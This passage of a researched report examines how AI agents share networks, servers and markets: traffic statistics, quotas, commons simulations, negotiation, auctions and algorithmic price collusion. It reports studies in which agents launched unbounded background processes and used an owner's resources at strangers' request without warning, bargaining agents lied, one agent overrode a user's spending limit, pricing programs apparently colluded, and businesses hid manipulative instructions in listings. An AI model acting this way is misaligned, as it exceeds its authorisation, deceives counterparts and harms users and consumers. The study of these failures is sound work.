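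Cloudflare announced in 2026 that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human. TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) found only 35.49% in Cloudflare's data for the third quarter. The first figure probably counts only requests for pages, while the second counts all requests. People make up a larger share of all requests because a browser that opens a page also requests its images and scripts. Both figures include older bots, so neither measures AI traffic alone.

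These counts probably miss some agents, since an assistant like Instinct may well pass for a person.

The share of requests is also a poor measure of the load on servers. *Bot traffic at Wikimedia*, a 2025 presentation by the Wikimedia Foundation, which operates Wikipedia, attributes 35% of the foundation's page views to bots but 65% of its most resource-intensive traffic. Human readers mostly request popular pages, which nearby servers store as ready-made copies. Crawlers request everything, including pages that the central servers have to generate afresh.

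All of these figures come from websites, so they don't show how much agents add to the load on a radio cell like B's or a model provider's servers like C's.

### Agents that use resources without approval

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents their own virtual machines and email accounts, plus a shared chat server. Over two weeks, they had twenty researchers try to break the agents, which ran on Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6.

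In one set of tests, someone other than the agents' owner tried to trap them in endless loops. One agent, told to watch its files until nothing changed, stopped properly after about three minutes. But when the tester told it to keep updating a file and checking that file's age, it started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. The tester also told two agents to answer each other's messages and always add a follow-up question. Their exchange continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). During that time, they designed a protocol for coordinating with each other without being asked to.

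Sixty thousand tokens is a small amount, roughly the length of a short novel. It is more worrying that there was no end point and that a stranger could use the owner's resources. In another case, a tester asked two agents to remember all their conversations with her, and their memory files grew with each one. She then sent a little over ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each, and the mail server stopped working. The agents had not warned their owner about the growing storage use.

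The testers provoked all of this, so the study shows that such failures can happen but not how often. It also describes a false alarm before the tests, when an owner shut down an agent that seemed stuck in a loop with another and later learned that a user had been prompting them every few messages.

### Quotas, backoff, prices and cut-offs

| Method | Who applies it | How it reduces load | Main weakness |
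|---|---|---|---|
| Quota | The resource's owner | Caps each client's use | Can leave capacity idle, and needs reliable identification of clients |
| Backoff | The client | Waits longer after each failure | Voluntary |
| Price | The owner | Makes users weigh the cost they cause | Favours those who can pay |
| Automatic cut-off | Either | Stops a task or client at a fixed limit | May stop useful work |

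Quotas are the most direct of the four. Google suggests, for example, letting no single client occupy more than 25% of a server's worker threads. A quota doesn't remove the load entirely, because the server still has to turn requests away. Google's *Handling Overload* points out that refusing a simple in-memory lookup takes almost as much work as answering it. If C gives company A one quota for all its users, heavy use by A's other customers can also cause C to refuse the patient's assistant.

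Backoff spreads retries over time. Google advises clients to add a random element to the wait, since clients that failed together would otherwise all retry together. A retry budget goes further by limiting the share of requests that can be retries. Goh (2018) gives the example of capping retries at 10% of a program's outgoing requests. Each layer then multiplies its total traffic by at most 1/0.9, and three layers multiply it by at most about 1.37. A few requests may still fail and retry several times, but the total load can't grow 64-fold.

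A toll can produce the planner's split in Pigou's example. If users of the second route pay a toll worth *x* hours, the route costs them 2*x* in total, and they stop joining it when 2*x* = 1. Deliberate delays can also help. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (2012) proves that adding suitable delays to two parallel routes lowers the worst ratio from 4/3 to about 1.19, even when the added delays are counted.

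Setting the right price is harder when a task needs capacity from several companies. In *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum*, Lovén, Saleh and colleagues (2026) simulated agents buying bundles of such capacity. A simple posted price that followed demand performed better than their more elaborate market in four of six high-load settings. Prices can also be set by auction or bargaining. Under any of these methods, someone watching a film can get capacity that a patient needs for a consultation if the viewer pays more.

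Cut-offs suit the runaway tasks that Shapira and colleagues found. A limit on messages or running time would have ended the nine-day exchange even if nobody had noticed it. Clients can also limit their own requests. In a method Goh describes, a client that keeps getting rejected starts dropping some requests before sending them, so the server doesn't have to reject them.

### When one provider's restraint benefits the others

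Backoff, or waiting before retrying, works well when everyone does it. If one provider's assistant waits after a failure and a rival's retries at once, the rival's is more likely to get the next free slot. A similar effect has been measured in congestion control, where the second version of BBR was more cautious than the first and lost capacity to Cubic connections. A provider that adds backoff may therefore make its own assistant slower and its competitors' faster.

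*Cooperate or Collapse*, by Piatti, Jin and colleagues, describes GovSim, a 2024 simulation that tested whether language-model agents could avoid this trap. In the fishing version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, then learn what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but the lake collapses if fewer than 5 tons are left. The agents can safely take 50 tons a month from a full lake, or 10 each.

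There is little room for error. If each agent takes 12 tons a month instead of 10, the lake is empty in the third month and each has caught 32 tons. If one agent takes only 6 while the others take 12, the lake lasts one month longer. If they divide the last fish in proportion to their usual catches, the careful agent ends up with about 23 tons and the other four with about 46 each. The careful agent catches over a quarter less than if it had also taken 12 a month, and the others each catch over 40% more.

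One study tested 15 models on managing a shared resource in three settings, including a pasture and a polluted river. Most models failed to make the resource last 12 months, and the best succeeded in fewer than 54% of runs. The agents overused the resource more when they couldn't talk to each other, and did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

Those results are out of date because the models are more than two years old. But better reasoning does not guarantee more cooperation. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues had models decide how much to contribute to a common fund. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 cooperated poorly, while some conventional models kept cooperation high. That game was different, and o1 is also old now, so how current models would behave remains an open question.

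The lake is also an imperfect model of a radio cell. Overfishing leaves fewer fish for the next month, but a crowded cell returns to full capacity as soon as traffic falls. GovSim fits resources that heavy use can deplete, such as a volunteer project's server budget.

People have often managed shared resources without exhausting them. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases of shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems, some of which had lasted for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 allowed residents to send only as many cows to the common pasture as they could feed over the winter. Such a rule is easy to check and ties each household's use to something it can't easily fake. In the lasting cases, it was generally clear who could use the resource, the users had a say in the rules, someone monitored use,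 and penalties started small and grew with repeated violations. Ostrom also described commons that failed, usually where several of these conditions were missing.

B's cell meets some of the conditions, because B knows which phones are connected and can measure what each one uses. But companies like A have no say in B's rules, and an assistant that is on the cell for one afternoon has little to gain from a good reputation there. Reid and colleagues expect controls to depend more on shared frameworks and collective action as agents move beyond a single organisation.

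The open web is further from Ostrom's conditions, because website operators often can't tell who is behind a request. The Wikimedia Foundation has turned to charging for access, through deals with Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and others. *Mining the commons* accepts that the deals can be seen as overdue cost recovery, but compares them to the enclosure of common land for private gain. It argues for a settlement among all the groups with a stake in Wikipedia.

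## Negotiation and markets between agents

Operator B can set quotas on its own cell, but it can't control company A's assistant, company C's servers or a rival's network. Companies in this position can still divide capacity by bargaining over it or pricing it.

Suppose twenty minutes of steady video is worth 60 cents to the patient and costs B 20 cents to provide. Any price in between leaves both better off. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard way to split such a gain, sets the price *p* at 40 cents, which maximises (60 − *p*)(*p* − 20). But the calculation requires both figures, and each side knows only its own. A's assistant has reason to claim that the video is worth 30 cents, and B's agent has reason to claim that it costs 50. If both do so, no price fits both claims, and they fail to make a deal that would have benefited both sides.

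### Bargaining between two slice agents

Agents can bargain over amounts as well as prices. In *LLM-Based Agentic Negotiation for 6G*, Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues (2025) simulated two slice agents much like those of Carballo González and colleagues. The agents divide 100 megahertz of radio bandwidth and 100 gigahertz of computing capacity. The delay target is 50 milliseconds for the ordinary data slice and 10 milliseconds for the critical slice. Both agents also try to save energy, so they have little reason to request much more than they need.

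A negotiation lasts up to five rounds:

1. The agents start from an earlier division stored in a shared memory.
2. Each agent runs its own digital twin many times under different radio conditions, which gives a range of possible delays for its share.
3. If both agents find their shares acceptable and the shares fit within the totals, they have a deal.
4. Otherwise, each agent looks at what the other would leave over. A small language model proposes one new share, and a conventional control program adjusts it until the twin predicts an acceptable delay or the capacity runs out.

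If the fifth round ends without a deal, the last shares stand and the memory records a failure.

The team compared two ways of judging a share. The first uses the average delay and ignores uncertainty. A share that gives a delay of 6 milliseconds 95% of the time and 30 milliseconds otherwise has an average delay of 7.2 milliseconds, so it passes a 10-millisecond test even though one packet in twenty arrives far too late. The second uses the conditional value at risk, the average delay in the worst cases. For the worst 5% here, that is 30 milliseconds, so the share fails. The risk-aware agent in the experiment considered a much smaller fraction of worst cases, aimed for 8 milliseconds instead of 10, and raised its risk estimate further when the twin's predictions varied widely.

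In 200 negotiations, the pair of agents that used averages missed the 10-millisecond target 11 times, and the risk-aware pair never missed it. But the risk-aware pair saved less energy, mostly between 2% and 15%, while the pair that used averages mostly saved between 26% and 30%.

The comparison makes the correction look better than it should. The average-based agent treats a share as wasteful if the average delay falls below 95% of the limit, so on the critical slice it accepts only average delays between 9.5 and 10 milliseconds. Any agent that aims so close to a limit will sometimes break it, whether or not it contains a language model. In the experiment by Carballo González and colleagues, the critical slice met its target under both kinds of planning. The paper also reports a 99.999th-percentile delay of 7.4 milliseconds for the average-based agent on that slice, which is hard to reconcile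 with 11 breaches in 200 trials.

The language model took about 1.3 seconds per proposal, so two agents that use all five rounds would need around 13 seconds. That is fast enough for planning slices but much too slow for the faster radio control loops.

### The pull of the opening offer

Anchoring is the tendency of an opening number to pull the final one towards it. *A Tutorial on Cognitive Biases in Agentic AI-Driven 6G Autonomous Networks* (Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested it with the same two kinds of slice and 60 megahertz of bandwidth. In one version, each agent opened with the minimum bandwidth needed to meet the delay target, according to its twin. In the other, each agent drew its opening at random from a range around that figure.

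Anchoring wasted capacity here, but both versions met the delay targets. With fixed openings, the ordinary data slice had delays of about 10 milliseconds, although it could have tolerated 50. With random openings, its delays rose to as much as 25 milliseconds, and median energy savings rose from about 12% to 17.5%. However, the random openings were also lower. The program centred them slightly below its estimate of the best value, while the fixed opening seems to have been set 5% above it. A lower fixed opening might have achieved much of the same saving.

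Anchoring also appears in bargaining over several terms at once. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, told agents what the other side wanted. The agents understood this early and accurately but didn't reliably get better deals, and opening offers largely determined the final terms. When the team required agents to name something in return for each concession, individual turns looked more strategic, but final agreements were no more efficient.

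### Agoran's broker

With more than two parties, a broker can propose divisions to all of them. In *Agoran*, Chatzistefanidis, Nikaein and colleagues (2025) built a marketplace that does this for mobile networks. Each customer describes its needs to its own agent in plain language. An optimisation program then produces three Pareto-optimal offers, meaning that no other division improves one measure (such as delay or cost) without making another worse. Each agent picks an offer and gives reasons, a mediator recommends one, and the network applies it once everyone has agreed.

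The design is modeled on the separation of powers. A legislative branch looks up regulations and contracts, an executive branch tracks the state of the network, and a judicial branch checks messages for manipulation. The judicial branch can warn an agent or fine it, which temporarily reduces its influence. In tests with deliberately hostile agents, warnings brought their proposals about 20% closer to the group's. The executive branch was weaker, with the best language model scoring 3.6 out of 5 on questions about the network's current state.

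On a real 5G cell with three slices, the agents agreed after a single exchange in each of four phases, including a sharp loss of signal quality and a planned shutdown. But they may have had little to disagree about. In the first phase, all three offers gave the video slice between 60.0 and 60.7 megabits per second and the factory slice a delay of 1.48 or 1.49 milliseconds. They differed mainly in energy use. The mediator had instructions to put energy first, and the agents chose the offer that used the least.

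The abstract reports 37% more throughput and 73% less delay than under a fixed division. In the text, the factory slice's throughput rose by up to 66%, from 35 to 58 megabits per second, when the factory switched at night from controlling robots to uploading logs. The delay fell from 5.7 to 1.5 milliseconds when the video company switched to a service that needs quick responses. Changing the division also saved 8.3% of the factory slice's radio capacity over the whole test. These results show the benefit of adjusting a division when customers' needs change. A simpler program could also make those adjustments.

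Agoran also gives each agent a trust score, and rejecting the mediator's recommendation lowers it by about 5% of the maximum. The penalty is small, but an agent that serves its principal faithfully will sometimes have to reject a recommendation. A's assistant would also need to know who instructs the mediator, which in Agoran is the broker's owner.

### Truthful auctions

An auction can remove the reason to misstate a value. Suppose B has two slots for steady video at three o'clock, and three assistants value a slot at 10, 8 and 5. But if winners had to pay their own bids, the first assistant would try to bid just above 5, and could lose a slot it values at 10 by bidding too low.

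Suppose three assistants bid their true values of 10, 8 and 5 for two slots, with at most one slot each. A Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction gives the slots to the two highest bidders, and each winner pays the value that the others lose because it takes part. Without the first assistant, the other two would get slots worth 8 + 5 = 13 to them, but with it they get only 8, so it pays 5. Without the second, the others would get 10 + 5 = 15, but with it they get 10, so it also pays 5.

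A winner's own bid does not affect what it pays. The assistant that values a slot at 8 gains 3 by bidding honestly. If it bids 20, it still pays 5, and if it bids 4, it loses the slot. The third assistant can win only by bidding more than 8, and it would then pay 8 for a slot it values at 5.

B could reach the same division with a posted price, because exactly two assistants want a slot at any price between 5 and 8. But B would first have to find a price in that range, and the assistants may mislead it while it searches.

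### Bundles that no prices can clear

Prices can fail when an agent needs several things together, which economists call complements. For example, the video link from an ambulance might need capacity at two radio sites along its route. Its agent values the two sites together at 3 and either site alone at nothing. A second agent needs only one site and values either at 2.

Prices clear the market if every agent gets what it would choose at those prices and anything unsold is free. No pair of prices does this:

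- If the ambulance gets both sites, each must cost at least 2 to keep the second agent away. The pair then costs at least 4, which is more than the ambulance's agent will pay.
- If the second agent gets one site, the other is unsold and must be free. The second agent would rather have the free one, unless both are free, and then the ambulance's agent wants both.
- If neither agent gets anything, both sites are free and both agents want them.

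B could accept an unsold site. At 1.60 per site, the ambulance's agent drops out and the second agent buys one. That outcome is stable, but it produces a value of 2 when 3 was possible.

A VCG auction still works here, giving the ambulance both sites for a total of 2, the value that the second agent loses. But the auctioneer has to compare every useful combination, and the exact calculation can be too slow when there are many resources. The patient's consultation is also a bundle because it needs B's radio capacity and C's computing time, but no single auctioneer sells both.

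### Laminar structures

Lovén and colleagues looked for dependencies between services that keep this problem manageable. The structure of these dependencies is laminar if, for any two shared resources, either the services that depend on one include all those that depend on the other, or no service depends on both. A tree, where every service has a single chain of resources above it, is always laminar.

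A greedy rule, which accepts the most valuable task first and continues while capacity remains, can choose badly when the structure is not laminar. In an invented example, two servers can each handle one task. Captioning (worth 2) needs server 1, image analysis (worth 2) needs server 2, and translation (worth 3) needs both. The lists of tasks that need each server are {captioning, translation} and {translation, image analysis}, which form a crossing because they overlap without nesting. The greedy rule picks translation, which fills both servers for a value of 3, although captioning and image analysis together would have been worth 4. If translation needed only server 1, the lists would not overlap, so the structure would be laminar and the greedy rule would correctly choose translation and image analysis.

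The greedy rule also rewards dishonest bids. If the captioning agent bids 3.10 instead of its true value of 2, the rule picks captioning first and then image analysis. The captioning agent's presence leaves the other agents with image analysis, worth 2, instead of translation, worth 3. Under VCG payments it pays that difference of 1 for a task worth 2 to it, whereas an honest bid would have won it nothing. Prices can still work, since a charge of 1.50 per server clears this market.

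Lovén and colleagues prove that, in a laminar structure where each task needs at most one ready-made slice, clearing prices exist and a program can quickly find the best division. VCG payments then make honest bidding every agent's best strategy. The proof covers one round at a time and excludes agents that share a budget across tasks.

The study tested this in 32,020 simulated runs. The main comparison used three structures with the same eight resources and capacities. At high load, the greedy rule missed the best division in 14.7% of rounds on the structure with one crossing, and never on the two laminar ones. The losses were small, and even in the worst of 2,000 rounds the rule achieved 95.3% of the best possible value. The effect on honesty may matter more. With 90 agents and one crossing, at least one agent could profit by lying in each of ten repetitions, while no agent could on the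 laminar structures.

Honesty also depends on the VCG payments. Agents could manipulate the team's other market, which adjusted prices step by step, even on the tree. Lying was profitable in 12 of the 20 combinations of agent numbers and capacity, and the most profitable lie was usually to overstate values by 10 to 30%.

A company called an integrator can repair a crossing by running the tangled part of the system itself and selling simple slices of it, offering only as much as it can guarantee to deliver. In the simulation, this cut the share of inexact rounds from 14.7% to zero, measured against the smaller amount on offer. It also reduced median delay by 17%, but only because the system accepted about 18 fewer units of work per round, a drop of roughly a fifth.

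Repairing the crossing with the integrator probably lost more value than the crossing itself. The crossing can have lowered total value by at most about 0.7% on average, since the greedy rule fell short in 14.7% of rounds and never by more than 4.7%. The integrator lowered it by about 2.9%, measured against a slightly different benchmark. In return, the integrator offers honest bidding and a simpler product to buy.

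A companion study, *Autonomic Federated-Market Orchestration for the Edge-Cloud Continuum* (Lovén, Morabito and colleagues, 2026), tested price signals on real computers. It set up four domains, each with a broker that sent its current prices to the others. Over 1,005 runs, average delays stayed within 1.5% of those under a central planner with the same number of coordinating programs. When the team overloaded the system, the market kept completing its work, while a method that sent jobs to each worker in turn completed as few as 3.3% of them. All four domains ran in one data centre, and the same team wrote all the brokers, so no broker had an incentive to misreport its prices.

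### Repeated dealing and the market operator

Honest bidding may be the best strategy in a single auction but not in one repeated every afternoon. If the second assistant honestly bids 8 today, B learns what a slot is worth to it. Tomorrow B can set a minimum price of 7.90, which cuts the assistant's gain from 3 to 0.10. An assistant that expects this should bid less today.

Bidders can also collude. If the two winners each pay the third assistant 1 to stay out of the auction, they no longer displace another bidder, so the VCG price falls from 5 to zero. Lovén and colleagues exclude such coalitions from their guarantee. Pricing agents may also collude without any agreement.

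The operator may cheat too. The three assistants send their bids privately to B, so B could invent a fourth bid of 7.90. Both winners would then pay 7.90, and B would collect 15.80 instead of 10. Neither winner could tell, because the result would look like an honest auction with a stronger rival. An integrator could similarly cheat by misreporting its capacity. Lovén and colleagues list both problems as open, and their simulated integrators never act in their own interest.

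The companion study's guarantee covers a single request for capacity, so it may not extend to a job with several steps. A's assistant might hand part of a job to another agent, which later cancels or rewrites what the first request paid for. Each request could then have had the best possible result even though the job as a whole did not.

### First offers in a simulated marketplace

The theory assumes that agents compare their options, but language-model agents often don't. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), an experiment by Microsoft and Arizona State University, simulated a market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer's agent looked for a restaurant or contractor that offered everything the customer wanted at the lowest price. It could search, ask questions, receive offers and pay. A purchase that missed any requirement was worth nothing to the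 customer.

When agents were given the three best search matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total benefit for customers. Results were worse when agents had to write their own searches, and worse still with longer lists of results. Going from three results to a hundred reduced customers' total benefit by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could choose from.

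Every model also tended to accept the first offer it received and stop looking. This differs from anchoring, in which an agent is drawn towards the first number in a negotiation. Bansal and colleagues estimate that a fast reply helped a business 10 to 30 times as much as a better offer. A business in such a market has more reason to buy faster servers than to cut its prices. If B and a rival both offered steady video, the patient could end up on whichever network's agent replied first.

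The team also had businesses try to manipulate the customers' agents. Some falsely claimed awards or made up reviews, some warned of food poisoning at competitors, and some hid instructions in their descriptions. The team found weaknesses across models.

All of these models are at least a year old, and newer ones may well compare more offers. The team suspects that its market design caused part of the problem, because agents that contact more poorly matched businesses are more likely to receive a bad offer first. A market could counter this by holding all offers until a deadline.

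### Agents of unequal strength

*Piearena language agents negotiating against Yale MBAs* describes agents that outperform trained business students at bargaining. If companies sell agents that differ in negotiating skill, users with weaker ones may lose money.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested negotiation between agents with real goods. Sixty-nine employees each received $100 and told a Claude model what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then traded for them without further instructions, making 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods.

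Anthropic also ran three simulated copies of the market. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, instead of Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku sold it.

People hardly noticed the price gap. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who used each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. The participants were volunteers from one company, trading with colleagues, so the gap could be larger or smaller among strangers. But strangers probably wouldn't notice it either, since a buyer seldom learns what a better agent would have paid.

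Other retail tests found a smaller gap. According to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than they did when both sides' agents were equally capable. One agent also ignored its user's $500 limit for a phone and agreed to pay $900 because that was a discount on the usual $1,000.

Telling an agent to bargain harder may not help. In Anthropic's experiment, aggressive instructions had no significant effect on prices once the analysis accounted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. More careful instructions could matter more. MIT Sloan describes a competition in which entrants from over 40 countries wrote prompts for agents that took part in more than 180,000 negotiations. The agents followed some classic principles of human bargaining but also used some new tactics specific to agents.

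Older methods can outperform language models at bargaining. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared several language models with 216 people and with statistical programs built for the task. The programs gained the most, by making aggressive proposals that others often rejected. People and language models gained about the same amount. A negotiating party might therefore do better with a small specialised program than with a general model.

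Delay is another weakness. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) had agents bargain over supply contracts. They reached a deal 98.9% of the time and realised 95.4% of the possible gain, but they needed about three rounds on average, while ideally rational bargainers would have needed 1.25. When the study accounted for the value lost to delay, the agents kept only 66.2% of the gain, compared with 96.4% for ideally rational bargainers. This second measure is more relevant when time is short, as with a video call that starts in ten minutes.

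### Deception and neutral mediators

Bargaining agents also lie. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), one agent sometimes knew things that the other didn't. Another language model, which had all the facts, judged whether each agent was honest. The better-informed agents were systematically dishonest, but their lies didn't get them better deals, even though their counterparts were somewhat too trusting.

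That could change with training. When the researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to get better deals, it bargained better but less honestly. When they trained buyer and seller together, the outcome favoured the seller, and their combined gains were lower than before training. A company that trains its agent only to make money could therefore end up with a dishonest agent without intending to.

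Developers are starting to look for limits on how hard their agents should bargain. Loupia (2026) reports in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* that Anthropic, before sending its own agents to negotiate, is asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing the other side.

Another approach uses a neutral mediator. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) describes a language model that talks confidentially with each side, works out what each cares about, and proposes a deal that binds them only if both accept. A's assistant could tell the mediator that the video is worth 60 cents without revealing this to B.

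The mediator would still need an operator that both sides trust. The study notes legal scholars' objection that a for-profit platform can't be fully loyal to both its users and its shareholders. If B ran the mediator, A would have good reason to keep quiet about the 60 cents.

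## Coordination that nobody designed

Agents can end up acting together in three main ways without negotiating. Similar agents may react alike to the same signal, even if none of them can detect the others. Agents may adapt to each other's actions, as two pricing programs do when each tracks the other's prices. And agents that deal with each other repeatedly may settle into a convention, a habit that works only because the others share it. The remedies differ, so while a random delay can keep similar agents from all reacting at once, it won't lower a price that two programs have settled on.

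### Many agents and one signal

Suppose *N* homes each have an agent that decides when to charge a battery. Each home's load varies around its average with a spread (standard deviation) of *s*. The correlation between any two homes' loads is *r*, which is 0 if they vary independently and 1 if they move in lockstep. The variance of the total load is then

*Ns*²(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

The homes' own variances add up to *Ns*². The rest comes from the pairs: each home has *N* − 1 others to move with, and each of these links adds *rs*². The square root of the whole expression gives the spread of the total. With *s* = 1 kilowatt, it comes to:

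| Correlation *r* | 100 homes | 1,000 homes | 10,000 homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 kW | 32 kW | 100 kW |
| 0.01 | 14 kW | 105 kW | 1,005 kW |
| 0.1 | 33 kW | 318 kW | 3,164 kW |
| 1 | 100 kW | 1,000 kW | 10,000 kW |

When homes are independent, most of the fluctuations in their loads cancel out. A correlation (*r*) of 0.1 is hard to notice between two homes, but it makes the total load of 1,000 homes vary ten times as much as it would if they were independent. Adding more homes can't reduce the spread per home below *s*√*r*, or about 0.32 kilowatts here, where *s* is the spread of a single home's load.

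We can treat each home's load as the sum of a part common to all homes and a part of its own. The correlation between homes is the fraction of the variance that comes from the common part. Shared data increases that fraction because agents receive the same price or weather forecast at the same moment. Shared models increase it too, because copies of one model tend to make the same decision when given the same information.

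Copies can even have the same arbitrary preferences. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), language-model agents that could pick any letter of the alphabet overwhelmingly chose A before they had any contact with each other. Copies choosing a charging time might likewise all pick 1:00 a.m. The grid operator can plan for that peak if it recurs every night, but planning is harder if the agents in thousands of homes all switch to a new time at once.

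Real data on shared software comes from large batteries in Australia's electricity market. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) uses data on 52 batteries at five-minute intervals from April 2025 to February 2026. Their owners mostly use bidding programs from outside providers, and two products, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, run about two thirds of the capacity whose provider is known. These are specialised bidding programs for large batteries, not language-model agents in homes. The table gives average within-day correlations for the period after July 2025, when the market operator began publishing how full each region's batteries are.

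| Pair of batteries | Level of bids | Timing of changes to bids |
|---|---|---|
| Same provider, same region | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Same provider, different regions | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Different providers, same region | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Different providers, different regions | 0.18 | 0.04 |

Shared software strongly affects when batteries change their bids. It affects the level of the bids only when the batteries are also in the same region and so face the same shortage or surplus. This suggests that shared models raise *r* most when the agents also have shared data.

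Buying from different providers would reduce the correlation but not remove it. If the loads of 1,000 agents were as correlated as these bids are within one region, the spread of their total would be about 610 with one provider and 480 with different providers.

The new data that made rivals' bids more alike also had a benefit. After the operator published it, battery bids rose when stored energy was scarce and fell when it was plentiful, so the batteries became better at saving energy for the hours when it was most needed.

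### Home-energy agents and the power grid

Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, apply this kind of reasoning to a future power grid. They chose the grid because a failure there can cause blackouts as well as financial losses. In their hypothetical scenario, a management system in each home schedules the heating, the washing machine and a battery to keep costs down, and sells surplus solar power. Some homes trade on the market directly. Others have a contract with an aggregator, a company that pools many homes and offers their combined capacity to the grid. The scenario assumes more capable agents at every level of the grid than operators have today.

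Their first scenario is herding in energy trading:

1. A favourable forecast for wind or solar power produces a positive signal, and several trading agents buy.
2. The price rises slightly.
3. Other agents and human traders, who follow price movements, buy as well.
4. Trade publications report the rise, which the first agents read as more good news.

At first, the agents all react to the same outside signal. After that, they react to effects they and others have caused, so the price can move far from the cost of producing power until a power-plant outage or a wave of selling brings it down.

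Darius and colleagues support the scenario with research on traders who followed the crowd during oil-price swings and financial crises. That is evidence of herding in energy markets, but it doesn't show that home agents would herd. Darius and colleagues also point out that agents selling when prices look too high and buying when they look too low would dampen the swings, so a mixed population may be safer than a uniform one. But a mixed population can also include agents that start false trends to profit from the followers, and prices become erratic in that scenario.

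The homes could cause trouble even without trading. Suppose a forecast of strong wind lowers the price from 1:00 a.m., and every home on a street starts charging its battery at that minute. If the local price then jumps and all the agents stop together, the load swings back and forth, much as traffic did between company A's relay servers and operator B's routes. Random start times would prevent much of this with few drawbacks.

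Some of this correlated behaviour is desirable. If agents in thousands of homes independently move charging from the early evening to a windy night, they reduce demand when the grid is busiest, without anyone coordinating them. This helps as long as the price reflects what the grid can carry and the homes don't all switch in the same minute.

### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Pricing programs can also reach a joint result by responding to each other's prices, though the result isn't always sensible. Hammond and colleagues describe two simple programs on Amazon that reacted to each other in 2011 until both listed a biology textbook for $24 million. The more serious worry is collusion, in which the programs keep prices high enough to hurt customers but low enough that people still buy.

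*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence from a real market. It covers German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The programs learn from past prices and sales but are not language-model agents. Clark and Ershov, who both helped write the study, explain its method in a 2023 article with the same main title.

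The team couldn't observe which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in four behaviours: how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to competitors, and how strongly it reacted to oil prices and to local weather. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these changed sharply within four weeks. About 20% of stations met the test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

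Stations that adopt new software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, so the team estimated the effect using the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a proxy for support from the brand's headquarters. Adoption raised margins by about 15%, but stations without a local competitor saw no increase. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40% compared with markets where none had. A 2020 working paper by Assad and the same team gave lower figures that many accounts still quote: 9% for stations with competitors and 28% for pairs in which both adopted.

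The pattern fits collusion better than it fits improved demand prediction alone, which should also have helped stations without competitors. The stations' responses also suggest collusion. Where all stations had adopted the software, a station became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase. A station has little reason to cut its price if it expects competitors to match the cut immediately.

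Hammond and colleagues read the results as a strong sign that the programs had adapted to collude. Clark and Ershov are more careful, saying that they know of no direct evidence of wrongdoing by any software company or petrol brand and don't know which product each station used. Harrington (2024) reports that one vendor's software, from a2i Systems, was widely used in Germany. If neighbouring stations had the same program, the high margins may have come from its design or from data it pooled, rather than from separate programs learning to coordinate.

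### Rivals with the same software

In the Australian battery market, Eschenbaum could often identify the software and so tested this question more directly. A battery owner profits from selling stored energy whenever the price is above what the energy would be worth later. An extra sale also lowers the regional price slightly, which costs other battery owners money. An independent owner should ignore that cost.

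Eschenbaum took bids in which a battery had held back capacity and recalculated the market result as if those bids had been lower. This gives the owner's gain *g* from the lower bids and the loss *h* to rival-owned batteries that use the same software. Holding back makes sense only if *g* − *λh* is zero or less, where *λ* is the weight on the rivals' losses. *λ* is 0 for an independent owner and 1 for software that treats all its customers as one company.

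In the evening peak, the estimate was close to 1. The effect appeared only where one provider ran more than about 30% of the battery capacity with bids near the market price. The real groups of batteries explained the bids better than 500 made-up groups, matched for size, of batteries with different providers. Eschenbaum puts the cost to consumers at about $5.5 million a year, which is small for a national market, though the battery fleet is growing quickly.

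The result depends on an estimate of what stored energy was worth at each moment and on public records of which battery used which software. It can't establish whether anyone at the providers intended the effect. Still, it suggests a risk in markets where competitors rent their agents from the same supplier. Such a market would look competitive if judged by the number of owners, even if one program made most of the decisions.

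### Language models that set prices

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether language-model agents keep prices high when nobody tells them to. In each of 300 rounds, two agents built on GPT-4 set prices for two firms with similar products. Each agent received both firms' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written in the previous round. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or of the competitor being a program. The agents could affect each other only through their prices.

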